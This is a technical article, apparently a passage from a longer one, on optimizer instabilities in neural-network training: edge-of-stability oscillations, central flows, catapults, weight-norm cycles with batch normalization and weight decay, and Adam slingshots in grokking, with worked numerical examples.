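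During each turn of this cycle, the loss and gradient norm can rise, the outputs swing and the sharpness drop, all within a short window. A feedback loop between two quantities causes these simultaneous jumps, which can happen without any new procedure forming inside the network.

### Following the smoothed path

Damian and colleagues analyzed a single unstable direction. Usually several directions reach the stability limit, and their oscillations interact, often chaotically. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) therefore modeled the path averaged over the oscillations instead of predicting each one. They call this smooth path a central flow.

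With one unstable direction, averaging the expanded gradient removes the term d·S·u, since the average displacement is zero. The term with d² remains:

```
dw/dt = −η·[∇L(w) + ½·σ²·∇S(w)]
```

Here σ² is the average of d². Cohen, Damian and colleagues found its value from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. This requires the downward push of the oscillation to cancel progressive sharpening exactly, which happens only when σ² is 2p/q in the notation above. The flow then follows the part of the gradient that doesn't raise the sharpness. For several unstable directions, a matrix of average products replaces σ².

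In one experiment, they trained a vision transformer, which classifies images, on part of CIFAR-10. Its sharpness reached the limit around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout and predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction. Gradient flow, the path that infinitesimal steps would follow, drifted far from the real weights after step 2,900. The oscillations therefore have a lasting effect on where training goes, but that effect builds up gradually.

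The central flow also separates progress from oscillation in the training loss. Because the curvature along the unstable direction is 2/η, the average loss is the loss at the center of the oscillation plus σ²/η. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a typical displacement σ of 0.02, the oscillation adds 0.04. Cohen, Damian and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow never rises. If the flow describes a run accurately, a rise in the raw loss at the edge of stability comes from the oscillation, not from the network losing something it had learned.

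The flow's derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is experimental. The flow becomes less accurate at higher learning rates, and large spikes can also make it inaccurate, especially with cross-entropy loss. It covers only full-dataset training, and the study did not address generalization.

### Sparse checkpoints

Researchers rarely save a large model at every step, so a regular oscillation can look like a single permanent change. Suppose the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction and each step multiplies their displacement by −1.1, as in the example with curvature 21. If the displacement is 0.001 at step 1,000, it is 0.117 at step 1,050, with the same sign because the number of flips is even. At step 1,051 it is −0.129.

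Let the network's output on one test example be 1.5 + 4d and its output on another 0.8 − 3d. The loss is 0.02 + 10.5d².

| Metric | Step 1,000 | Step 1,050 | Step 1,051 | Mean of the metric at 1,050 and 1,051 | Metric at the mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on example A | 1.50 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Output on example B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.19 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Loss | 0.020 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.020 |

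Checkpoints every 50 steps would capture only steps 1,000 and 1,050, between which one output rises, another falls and the loss grows eightfold. If the oscillation kept a constant amplitude after that, all later checkpoints would show the same shifted outputs, because they fall on the same side of the swing. A later cut in the learning rate could end the oscillation and return every metric to its old value, which would look like another reorganization. If the checkpoints were an odd number of steps apart, the outputs would visibly alternate.

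Averaging two consecutive steps brings the outputs back to within 0.03 of where they started. They don't return exactly because the oscillation is still growing. Averaging the loss doesn't help, because the loss is high on both sides of the oscillation. It returns to 0.020 only when measured at the averaged weights. The steps must also be consecutive, since a mean over checkpoints 50 steps apart would preserve the shift.

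*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports this kind of alternation in a small transformer trained by gradient descent, which oscillated with a period of two steps over a hundredfold range of learning rates. Two to six eigenvalues exceeded 2/η by 5% to 14%, while the curvature along the actual step equaled 2/η. The leading eigenvalues also changed order at every step, which can make a standard method for estimating sharpness return too low a value, so an apparent jump in sharpness can come from the estimate itself.

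### The delay before a jump

A metric can also jump well after the event that caused it. In the small CIFAR-10 network, for example, the spike came 215 steps after the crossing. Itin measured such delays in a small network that he had already trained on 2,000 images of clothing. He ran gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9 and adjusted the learning rate at every step so that the ratio of the sharpness to its limit rose at a nearly constant speed. A second copy of the network started 10⁻⁶ away along the sharpest direction and took the same steps. He tracked the distance between the copies in that direction to see when the instability took hold.

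Itin ran 81 such ramps. As in his calculation for a single weight, the distance shrank, by up to eight orders of magnitude, and then had to grow back by the same factor. In every run it returned to its initial size at the same step as in a linear model with no fitted constants. He excluded three other runs from the comparison.

The delay was longer when the ramp began at a lower ratio. With the ratio rising by 0.003 per step, a ramp that began at 0.1 had reached 1.115 by the time the distance returned to 10⁻⁶, about 38 steps after the crossing. A ramp that began at 0.9 had reached only 1.020, about 7 steps after the crossing. A deviation of 10⁻⁶ is far too small to show in a loss curve, so any visible jump would come later.

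Adding random noise to the second copy's gradients shortened the delay. When Itin used noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷ per weight, the exit came at a ratio of 1.05 to 1.06 for every ramp that began at 0.5 or below. With 10⁻⁵, it came as soon as the ratio passed 1. Ordinary batches probably add more noise than that, so long delays of this kind should matter mainly in full-dataset training. In a larger image network, ResNet-32, where the sharpness rose without any ramp, faster sharpening came with a larger overshoot, as the theory predicts. But the overshoots were larger than predicted, and Itin did not find out why.

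An instability can begin dozens or hundreds of steps before the metrics jump, so looking for its cause at the step where they jump is risky. A batch or schedule change at that step may be unrelated.

### A catapult with two weights

At the edge of stability, training raises the sharpness to the stability limit, but a network can also start well above that limit. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) showed in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* that the loss then often shoots up, the curvature falls, and training converges in a flatter region. They called this the catapult effect.

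The smallest example has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Any pair whose product is 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest, at 2, where both weights equal 1. Farid ran gradient descent on this loss at a learning rate of 0.95, for which the limit is 2.11. He started near w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4, where the curvature was 2.74. The loss rose from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps, about tenfold, and training then settled at a curvature of 2.01. Starting from exactly 1.6 and 0.4 gives nearly the same run:

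| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Product | Loss | w₁² + w₂² | w₁² − w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.065 | 2.72 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.208 | 3.91 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.645 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 2.34 | −0.22 |

The last column shows why the valley gets flatter. Substituting the update into w₁² − w₂² shows that each step multiplies this imbalance by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error w₁w₂ − 1. Small errors hardly change the imbalance, but at step 2 the error is −1.14 and the factor is −0.16, so one step removes most of it. On the valley floor, the curvature equals the square root of 4 plus the imbalance squared. An imbalance of 2.40 would give a curvature of 3.12, which is too high for training to settle at this learning rate. After the spike, the imbalance is about −0.2 and the corresponding curvature is 2.01.

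With a tiny learning rate, the imbalance would have stayed near 2.40, and training would have ended with a curvature of 3.12 and a weight norm of 1.77. The catapult ends with a lower curvature and a norm of 1.42. The product of the weights is 1 in both cases, so the two trained models give the same output for every input, despite the loss spike during the catapult. A flatter minimum therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned something different.

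### From two weights to wide networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues derived the same behavior for a network with a hidden layer of n linear units, trained on one example with a target of zero. Let f be the output and λ the top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. This kernel compares training examples by how changes in the weights affect the output on each of them, and with squared error its top eigenvalue is a measure of curvature. The updates are exactly

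```
fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n)·fₜ
λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)·(ηλₜ − 4)
```

In a wide network, f²/n is tiny at first, so λ hardly changes. If ηλ is below 2, the output shrinks to zero and the curvature stays as it was. For ηλ between 2 and 4, the output grows until f² is comparable to n. Because ηλ − 4 is negative, λ then drops, and once it is below 2/η the output shrinks. For ηλ above 4, the curvature rises along with the output and training diverges. In networks with ReLU units, the upper limit on ηλ was closer to 12 than to 4. The loss rose for fewer than 10 steps in the two deep networks plotted, so a log with one entry per 100 steps could show the lower curvature without the loss spike.

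The change in curvature also ended early. Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced a network after 10 steps with its linear approximation, which can't develop new features. For learning rates up to about 4/λ, with λ measured at the start, the approximation reached the same accuracy as the real network, so any effect of the catapult on the features in these runs was complete within 10 steps.

The evidence on generalization is mixed. With a fixed number of steps, learning rates in the catapult range gave the best test accuracy in every case Lewkowycz and colleagues tried. Because a larger learning rate also moves the weights farther in the same number of steps, they also compared runs with equal values of the learning rate times the number of steps. In that comparison, a convolutional network performed equally well at small and large learning rates, and its accuracy did not correlate with curvature.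 A Wide ResNet, a deeper image classifier, still did best in the catapult range. All these experiments used squared error. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extended the theory to classification losses, where catapults also led to flatter minima, and reported the best generalization in the catapult range for linear networks.

A catapult can also ruin a network. Itin trained ResNet-32 with momentum, at learning rates that put the initial sharpness at two or four times the limit. Five of the ten runs diverged. The other five catapulted into a state where the network gave nearly the same output for every image, with losses of 0.060 to 0.090, compared with 0.09 for always predicting the class average. All five runs with initial sharpness at half the limit trained normally. Farid considers it an open question whether the spikes in large language model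 training are catapults.

### Whether catapults change the learned features

*Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that catapults affect what a network learns. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch. The paper's first aim was to show that the spikes common in SGD training are catapults.

They split the squared error into parts along the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. In full-dataset training on 128 images, the spike appeared in the five leading directions, while the error in the other directions kept falling almost without interruption. The spike therefore left most of the fit to the data undisturbed, which helps explain why the loss recovers so quickly. With random batches, each batch has its own highest stable learning rate. In three kinds of small network, the learning rate exceeded that limit on about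 95% to 97% of the steps where the loss rose. The top eigenvalue of the kernel also dropped at each spike, as expected in a catapult.

To measure features, Zhu and colleagues used the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

```
G = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ
```

The gradients here are with respect to the input x, so G shows which changes in the input affect the output most. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the network's G and that of the true function. It rises as the network stops responding to irrelevant inputs. For example, one of the test functions is x₁x₂. If there are ten independent inputs with equal variance, a network equally sensitive to all ten has an alignment of 0.45, one sensitive only to x₁ has 0.71, and one sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, and equally to both, has 1.

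On a synthetic dataset, smaller batches gave better alignment and a lower test loss:

| Batch size | Test loss | AGOP alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 (full dataset) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Smaller batches also produced more catapults, and the pattern held across three synthetic and four image datasets. But smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, and each update is noisier. With 2,000 examples, a batch size of 5 gives 400 updates per pass, while a full batch gives one.

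Zhu and colleagues ran a control with the learning rate at one fortieth of the full-dataset limit instead of half, and batch size then had little effect on test performance. This would be expected if catapults caused the original effect, but a smaller learning rate also reduces the movement caused by noisy gradients, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

Their full-dataset experiments do rule out batch noise. In these, they raised the learning rate several times during training to set off repeated catapults. Alignment improved and test error fell as the catapults accumulated. Here the learning rate is the confound, because each increase also speeds up training. Such an advantage can vanish under a fairer comparison, as it did for the convolutional network that Lewkowycz and colleagues compared at equal training time. In Itin's tests of modified optimizers on ResNet-18, matching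 the effective learning rates likewise removed most of the difference for a variant of Adam.

Another control supports the feature explanation more specifically. When the true function depended on every input direction, leaving no irrelevant ones, catapults brought no comparable improvement in alignment or test performance. A general benefit of higher learning rates would not obviously disappear in that case.

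The results on image datasets are harder to interpret because the true function is unknown. Zhu and colleagues used a state-of-the-art model in its place, so high alignment means that a network resembles a good classifier, and such a network would be expected to make fewer errors. Alignment also tracked test performance across seven optimizers, including Adam, which suggests that it goes with good generalization however the network was trained.

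AGOP has an advantage over weight norms and curvature. It depends only on how the output responds to the input, so changing the weights without changing the function can't alter it. In the two-weight catapult, it would be the same at every minimum. A rise in alignment therefore means the function has changed. But AGOP doesn't show which parts of the network caused the change, and two networks with different mechanisms could have the same AGOP.

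*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2023), by Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, connects the edge of stability with threshold neurons, units that stay inactive until their input passes a certain level. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites this work. Researchers can check for such units directly in the weights, and switching them off would show whether the network relies on them.

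## Cycles of the weight norm in networks with batch normalization and weight decay

A network with normalization layers, such as LayerNorm or batch normalization, can also become unstable because its weights have shrunk. Batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, subtracts each unit's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights feeding into a unit double, its activations and their standard deviation also double, so the normalized output stays the same. Such weights are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying them by any positive number changes no prediction. Without normalization, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit would generally change the predictions unless its outgoing weights were halved.

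### Same output, different step

The norm of scale-invariant weights still affects how they train. Doubling the norm halves the gradient, because a change of a given size rotates the weights half as far. Each gradient step is then half as large and acts on weights with twice the norm, so it rotates them a quarter as far.

Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, used a two-weight function with this property, x²/(x² + y²). At a learning rate of 0.1, three points in the same direction give:

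| Weights (x, y) | Norm | Function value | Gradient norm | Effective learning rate | Turn in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.36 | 0.192 | 0.004 | 0.22° |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 5.5° |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.92 | 0.4 | 21° |

The effective learning rate is the learning rate that would change the weights' direction by the same amount if the weights had norm 1. For plain gradient descent, it is η/‖w‖². For Adam, it is η/‖w‖, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

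Curvature also depends on the norm. Halving the norm of scale-invariant weights quadruples the sharpness, for example from 60 to 240. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent is stable only up to a sharpness of 200, so this change would make it unstable even though the network still computed the same function. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) attributes an instability of this kind to the norm rather than to curvature. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because shrinking the weights also raises the measured sharpness.

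### Why the norm doesn't settle

Since the length of scale-invariant weights has no effect on the loss, the gradient has no component along them. Every gradient step is perpendicular to the weights and, by Pythagoras, makes them longer. Weight decay makes them shorter. Let ρ be the norm and g̃ the effective gradient, the size the gradient would have at norm 1. Then

```
ρ²ₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)²·ρ²ₜ + η²·g̃²ₜ/ρ²ₜ
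```

where λ is the decay coefficient. For small ηλ, the two effects cancel when ρ² = g̃·√(η/2λ), which gives an effective learning rate of √(2ηλ)/g̃. As the network fits its data and g̃ falls, the balancing norm falls too and the effective learning rate rises.

At the balance point, each step turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, however small the gradient has become. For a learning rate of η = 0.01 and weight decay of λ = 0.001, that is 0.26°. Steps normally get shorter as training nears a minimum, but here weight decay makes up for the smaller gradient by shrinking the weights.

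The norm takes a long time to get there. With these settings and no gradient, ρ² halves in about 35,000 steps. That would be 89 epochs (passes through the training data) in the experiments of Lobacheva and colleagues, which took 391 steps per epoch.

### Three phases of a cycle

Lobacheva and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, for 1,000 epochs at constant learning rates. In their main experiments, they froze the last layer and the adjustable parameters of the normalization layers, so that all the trained weights were scale-invariant. Training did not converge for good. It destabilized, recovered and destabilized again, in a regular cycle:

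| Phase | Training loss | Effective gradient | Weight norm | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fitting | Falls from a high level | Large, then fading | Rises | Falls |
| B: shrinking | Low | Small | Falls | Rises |
| C: destabilization | Jumps | Jumps | Jumps shortly afterwards | Drops as the norm grows |

Phase A gave way to phase B at about the time the network reached near-zero training error. During the second half of phase B, the angle between successive weight vectors began to grow, well before the loss began to rise. In phase C, the loss started rising before the norm did. The larger norm then lowered the effective learning rate and stopped the divergence, much as a growing v ends a spike in Adam. As with the delayed jumps in plain gradient descent, the cause had built up beforehand, in this case over dozens of epochs.

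Experiments that fixed the weight norm support this explanation. When Lobacheva and colleagues held the norm constant by rescaling the weights after every step, the cycles disappeared, and the loss either converged or stayed high depending on the norm they chose. They also fixed the norm partway through a run that had originally destabilized at epoch 200. Fixing it at epoch 150 prevented the jump. When they fixed it at epoch 180, the loss rose once but not again, which suggests that the instability was already under way.

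Full-dataset training produced the same cycles, so they don't require batch noise. They don't require a network either, since the two-weight function goes through the same phases when trained with weight decay at a learning rate of 1. Without weight decay, its training converges. The function's curvature at the minimum is 2/ρ², so at this learning rate gradient descent is stable only while the norm is above 1, and weight decay repeatedly shrinks the norm below 1.

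### What changes in a jump

In a fully scale-invariant network, predictions depend on the direction of each layer's weights but not on their norm. As the norms shrink in phase B, the effective learning rate and the sharpness therefore rise. The shrinking itself does not change the output, although gradient steps still turn the weights slightly. The rise in the loss during phase C must come entirely from changes in direction.

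The jump in the norm is a by-product of those changes. Ignoring weight decay, a step that turns the weights by an angle θ lengthens them by a factor of 1/cos θ. One turn of 45° adds 41% to the norm, and a hundred turns of 5.7° add 65% in total, even if they alternate back and forth and leave the weights pointing where they started. So a large jump in the norm means that the direction moved a lot, but not necessarily that it ended up somewhere new.

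To find out where the network ended up after a cycle, Lobacheva and colleagues compared the minimum reached in that cycle with later checkpoints from the same run. They measured the cosine similarity between the weights, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for independently trained networks. They also combined the predictions of the two checkpoints into an ensemble, which is no better than either checkpoint alone if both make the same mistakes. They compared the ensemble's gain with the gain from combining two independently trained networks.

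Within a cycle, the similarity stayed close to 1 and the ensemble was about as accurate as a single network. After each jump, the similarity fell and the ensemble improved. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the similarity fell only to about 0.5 over many cycles, and the ensemble never became as accurate as an ensemble of two independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the similarity fell faster and the ensemble soon matched such an ensemble. Neighboring minima were still usually more alike than independently trained networks.

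The ensemble result is the stronger evidence, because cosine similarity can also fall when the layers' weight norms change relative to one another, which leaves the function unchanged. The result shows that the jumps changed which images the networks misclassified, but not that the mechanism changed. Two networks could misclassify different images while relying on similar features, and the study included no interventions on individual parts of the networks.

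Early in training, before the cycles became regular, test error fell after each destabilization and ended lower than in the fixed-norm runs.

### Learning rate and weight decay

The length of a cycle is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), so doubling either the learning rate η or the weight decay λ should make the jumps about twice as frequent. For the small network on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.001, cycles appeared at learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.001, the norm didn't shrink enough in 1,000 epochs, and at 1, the loss stayed too high for phase B to begin. The learning rates with the lowest test error were among those that produced cycles.

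Runs with the same product ηλ settled into similar cycles even when η and λ differed, though they took different amounts of time to get there. An exact symmetry explains the similarity. Multiplying the initial weights by c, the learning rate by c² and the weight decay by 1/c² leaves the sequence of functions the network computes during training unchanged, although every logged norm differs by a factor of c.

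The cycles persisted when Lobacheva and colleagues trained all the weights, used momentum and augmented the images with random crops and flips. They also appeared with Adam and with layer normalization. Augmentation delayed them, because the training loss took longer to become small. The team suggests that researchers rarely see the cycles because most runs are too short or reduce the learning rate before phase C. When the last layer is trainable, the norm of its weights affects the output, because a larger norm makes the predictions more confident.

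### Three regimes at a fixed norm

Earlier studies disagreed about whether batch normalization and weight decay lead to a steady norm or to instability. Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, found conditions for both. They held the total norm constant, which also fixes the overall effective learning rate, and trained networks at many different values of it:

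- **Convergence.** At low effective learning rates, the training loss fell to very low values.
- **Chaotic equilibrium.** At medium rates, the loss fluctuated around a level well above the minimum but below random guessing.
- **Divergence.** At high rates, the network did no better than guessing.

They explain the boundary between convergence and equilibrium with a sum of three copies of the two-weight function, multiplied by 1, 2 and 4. A copy with multiplier α converges only if the squared norm of its own two weights exceeds ηα. The multipliers add up to 7, so if the squared norms add up to 1, all three copies can converge only when η is below 1/7, or about 0.143. With η at 0.1, the summed function fell toward zero. At 0.2 it leveled off, and their formula puts that level at 1. At 0.5 it moved erratically.

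When networks were trained with weight decay and their weight norm was free to change, the periodic jumps appeared at the higher learning rates of the convergence regime. In this regime the gradients become small, so weight decay shrinks the norm. In the equilibrium regime the gradients stay large enough to balance weight decay and keep the norm steady. According to Itin's summary, Sadrtdinov and colleagues later found that the best initial learning rates lie just above the convergence threshold.

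Kodryan and colleagues also changed the effective learning rate of converged networks. At a lower rate, a network stayed in the same basin, or low-loss region. A much higher rate eventually made it leave and settle in a flatter basin, with better generalization at the same training loss. The loss was high along the straight line between the old and new weights. Weight decay raises the effective learning rate during phase B, so this experiment is close to a controlled version of a cycle's jump. The total weight norm was constant, so it could not explain the change in generalization.

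Some ResNet-18 runs jumped periodically even though the total weight norm was fixed. Kodryan and colleagues suspect that the norms of some groups of weights had become very small while others grew, which would not show up in a log of the total norm. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) supports monitoring each layer's norm separately. In its experiments on handwritten digits, sustained drops of a layer's norm below its stability boundary coincided with disturbances in training, and the first layer played the largest role. There were no pronounced loss spikes when weight decay applied only to the output layer, which is not scale-invariant.

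### Norms in language model training

In language models, the same balance can make several metrics drift together without any loss spike. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, rewrote the balance condition for normalized layers as a ratio of gradient norm to weight norm:

```
‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)
```

Most training schedules lower η toward zero. A tenfold cut raises the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm at the balance point about 3.2-fold, although the actual norms lag behind their balance values near the end of training. In a model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled late in training while the weight norm fell quickly. The angle the weights turn per step at the balance point, √(2ηλ), shrinks as η falls, even though these changes in the norms resemble the approach to an instability.

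Defazio's remedy, AdamC, reduces weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the target ratio constant. It removed most of the rise in the gradient norm and lowered the loss, so the rise was more than a harmless change of scale. The theory fits transformers only approximately, because not all of their linear layers feed directly into a normalization layer. The balance may also take a very long time to reach. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) found steadier norms with AdamC in an image transformer, but the model did not seem to have reached a steady state even after 300 epochs.

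The Muon optimizer orthogonalizes the momentum matrix, so the size of its updates doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), constant weight decay under Muon let the weight norm fall by about 60% from its peak, while decay that shrank with the learning rate kept the norm nearly constant. At a given learning rate, a 60% smaller norm makes the effective learning rate 2.5 times as large.

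Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much the weight norm matters apart from its effect on the effective learning rate, η/‖W‖. They trained pairs of models with very different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio η/‖W‖ at every step. In 26 comparisons, covering AdamW, Muon and a third optimizer, the loss curves differed by less than 0.005 on average. Changing only the random seed in one representative setup produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016. They also removed weight decay from a run and adjusted only the learning rate to match the original ratio. The new loss curve matched the original to within 0.0048 on average.

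Training runs can therefore have nearly the same loss curve but very different norm curves. Scale invariance alone does not explain this, because transformers are only partly scale-invariant. Making the models more scale-invariant, by holding the adjustable gains in their normalization layers constant, made the loss curves match less closely.

The result also holds better for gradual changes than for sudden ones. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues made the learning rate and norm oscillate together, the average difference grew from 0.0028 with two oscillations per run to 0.0075 with 32. They did not test a jump as abrupt as phase C. They also caution that models with matching loss curves may have different internal representations.

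## The slingshot as first reported in grokking experiments

A slingshot is also a cycle in a weight norm, but it occurs without weight decay, and the norm grows rather than shrinks before the loss spikes. Thilak and colleagues discovered it while studying grokking, when they noticed that networks tended to start generalizing around the time of these instabilities. Their work is the main source of the idea that an optimizer instability can accompany a real change in what a network has learned.

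### The training runs

Their main example is division modulo 97, the task on which Power and colleagues had reported grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98, ε = 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay. Each batch contained 512 equations.

The network's accuracy on the training equations was high by about step 300. Its validation accuracy, on equations it had not trained on, didn't begin to improve until after step 100,000. Meanwhile, the validation loss fell, rose and then dropped rapidly toward zero. The loss can change while accuracy stays the same because it also depends on confidence. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the answer is wrong both times, but the loss on that equation rises by 2.3.

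### One cycle, metric by metric

Besides losses, accuracies and norms, Thilak and colleagues tracked two less common metrics:

```
relative feature change    = ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖ / ‖hₜ‖
curvature along the update = uₜᵀHₜuₜ / ‖uₜ‖²
```

Here h is the output of one transformer layer, u is the optimizer's update and H is the Hessian. Once the network had fitted its training data, the metrics went through the same sequence repeatedly:

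- The norm of the last layer, which turns features into logits, grew rapidly and then leveled off abruptly.
- The training loss stayed low while the norm grew. It spiked when the growth stopped, as the network misclassified some training examples, and fluctuated widely during the plateau.
- Validation accuracy typically jumped upward around the transition from growth to plateau.
- The relative feature change was small during the growth and large at the transition.
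- The curvature along the update peaked briefly at the transition and settled again.

They also measured how far the weights had turned from their initial direction, using the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). Scaling all the weights equally doesn't change this distance, so growth of the norm alone can't raise it. The last layer turned away from its initial direction faster than the earlier layers. The earlier layers, which produce the features, turned farther in runs with slingshots than in those without.

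### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues suspected that the norm grows until the loss becomes too sharply curved for Adam, and that a large step then flings the weights into a different region. They illustrated the idea with a simplified Adam that keeps no running averages, so that each step is η·g/(|g| + ε). On a parabola with curvature a, this optimizer is certain to converge only if

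```
a < 2ε/η
```

In the worst case, where Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, has fallen to zero, Adam without momentum is stable only if the curvature of the loss is below 2ε/η. Here η is the learning rate and ε is the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update. At a learning rate of 0.001, the limit is 0.00002 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for ε = 10⁻⁵. This led to the prediction that a larger ε would prevent slingshots, which it did.

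The simplified optimizer doesn't move the weight very far, though. Its steps never exceed η, so above the limit the weight ends up bouncing between two points about 0.0005 on either side of the minimum. A large jump would have to come from many weights moving at once. In the transformer, 450,000 weights that each moved by 0.001 would together move the weight vector a distance of about 0.67.

The measured peak in curvature fits the hypothesis, but the loss spike could also have caused it. The curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is q(1 − q), where q is the probability the network gives the correct class. This is about 10⁻⁷ when 1 − q is 10⁻⁷, and 0.25 when q is one half. A confident network that suddenly starts making mistakes will therefore show higher curvature whatever caused the mistakes. The metric also uses the ordinary Hessian, while Adam's stability depends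 on the preconditioned one. Thilak and colleagues acknowledged having no satisfactory theory of the slingshot. Liu and colleagues later disputed the curvature hypothesis and attributed slingshots to rounding errors in the loss.

### Where slingshots appeared

Thilak and colleagues looked for slingshots well beyond the division task:

| | Slingshots | No slingshots |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizers | Adam, AdamW, RMSProp | Adagrad, SGD with or without momentum |
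| Networks | Transformers, fully connected networks, convolutional networks with or without batch normalization, six-layer linear networks | None reported |
| Data | Modular arithmetic, CIFAR-10, synthetic data with 128 inputs | Low-dimensional synthetic data |

Like Adam, RMSProp divides each gradient by the root of a running average of its square. Adagrad instead uses the sum of all past squared gradients, which can never shrink, and SGD has no such denominator. Slingshots appeared only with the optimizers whose denominator can become small again late in training.

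On the synthetic data, slingshots occurred even with β₁ = β₂ = 0, where v is just the latest squared gradient. In that case v can't decay slowly, but the step size can still jump suddenly when the gradient returns from far below ε to well above it, as in Meta's largest language model. Some other combinations of β₁ and β₂ produced no slingshots, and training diverged with β₂ = 0 and β₁ above 0.2.

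As with the one-parameter quadratic, the metrics can go through a whole slingshot cycle without the network discovering a better solution. Slingshots occurred in a six-layer linear network, which can only compute a linear function of its input, so they can't have come from learning a nonlinear procedure. A vision transformer trained on just 1,000 CIFAR-10 images went through five clear cycles. Thilak and colleagues expected no generalization from so few images and tracked only the training metrics.

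Liu and colleagues largely replicated the basic observation. They repeated all of these configurations except the linear networks, and saw spikes in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with a fully connected network, a vision transformer and two convolutional networks. They saw none in ResNet-18, which the original experiments had not included.

### From slingshots to generalization

The features hardly change while the norm grows and change quickly at the transition, so a new internal representation would have to form mostly at the transition. This is one argument that slingshots help networks generalize. Another is that Thilak and colleagues found grokking almost exclusively in runs with slingshots when they trained without explicit regularization. They concluded that the slingshot reflects a useful bias in adaptive optimizers toward solutions that generalize. *The Slingshot Effect* by Thilak,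 Littwin and colleagues (2024), the journal version, makes the same claim slightly more cautiously, describing grokking as occurring "predominantly" at the onset of slingshots but still as absent without them.

They called the instability accidental, noted that it prolongs training, and expected that there are more efficient ways to get this result.

### Small changes that accumulate

The relative feature change compares each step only with the one before, so it can stay small while the features slowly move a long way. If a layer's output grows by 0.01% per step, the metric stays at 0.0001, but after 20,000 steps the output is more than seven times as large. A single 10% jump would raise the metric to 0.1, a thousand times higher, even though it would leave the features much closer to where they began.

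Something like this seems to happen before slingshots. Liu and colleagues found that the average of the features entering the last layer grows rapidly before the loss spikes. So the claim that features stay constant during the growth phase is true only in the sense that they change little at each step.

A large value at the transition also doesn't mean that the network has found a new method. As with the norm jumps in networks with batch normalization, the features can move a lot and still end up where they started. The cosine distance from the initial weights avoids this problem because it compares the current weights with the initial ones, regardless of how much they moved in between. But it doesn't distinguish useful movement from damage. If an update as long as the current weight vector moved the weights of a large network in a random direction, that direction would be almost perpendicular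 to both the current and the initial weights. The cosine similarity to the initial weights would then fall by about 29%, and the distance would rise accordingly, even if the update had ruined the network.

Validation accuracy is better evidence, since a rise from chance to near-perfect shows that the network's function has changed in a useful way. What happened inside the network is less clear, because Thilak and colleagues did not test its mechanism by switching off or replacing any of its parts.

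### The epsilon sweep

The most direct evidence that grokking depends on slingshots comes from runs on the division task that differed only in ε. The last column gives the size of Adam's step, calculated for a weight whose gradient holds steady at 10⁻⁷:

| ε | Slingshot cycles | Grokking | Step at a gradient of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | Most | Earliest | 0.91η |
| 10⁻⁷ | Fewer | Later | 0.50η |
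| 10⁻⁵ | None | None in 500,000 steps | 0.01η |

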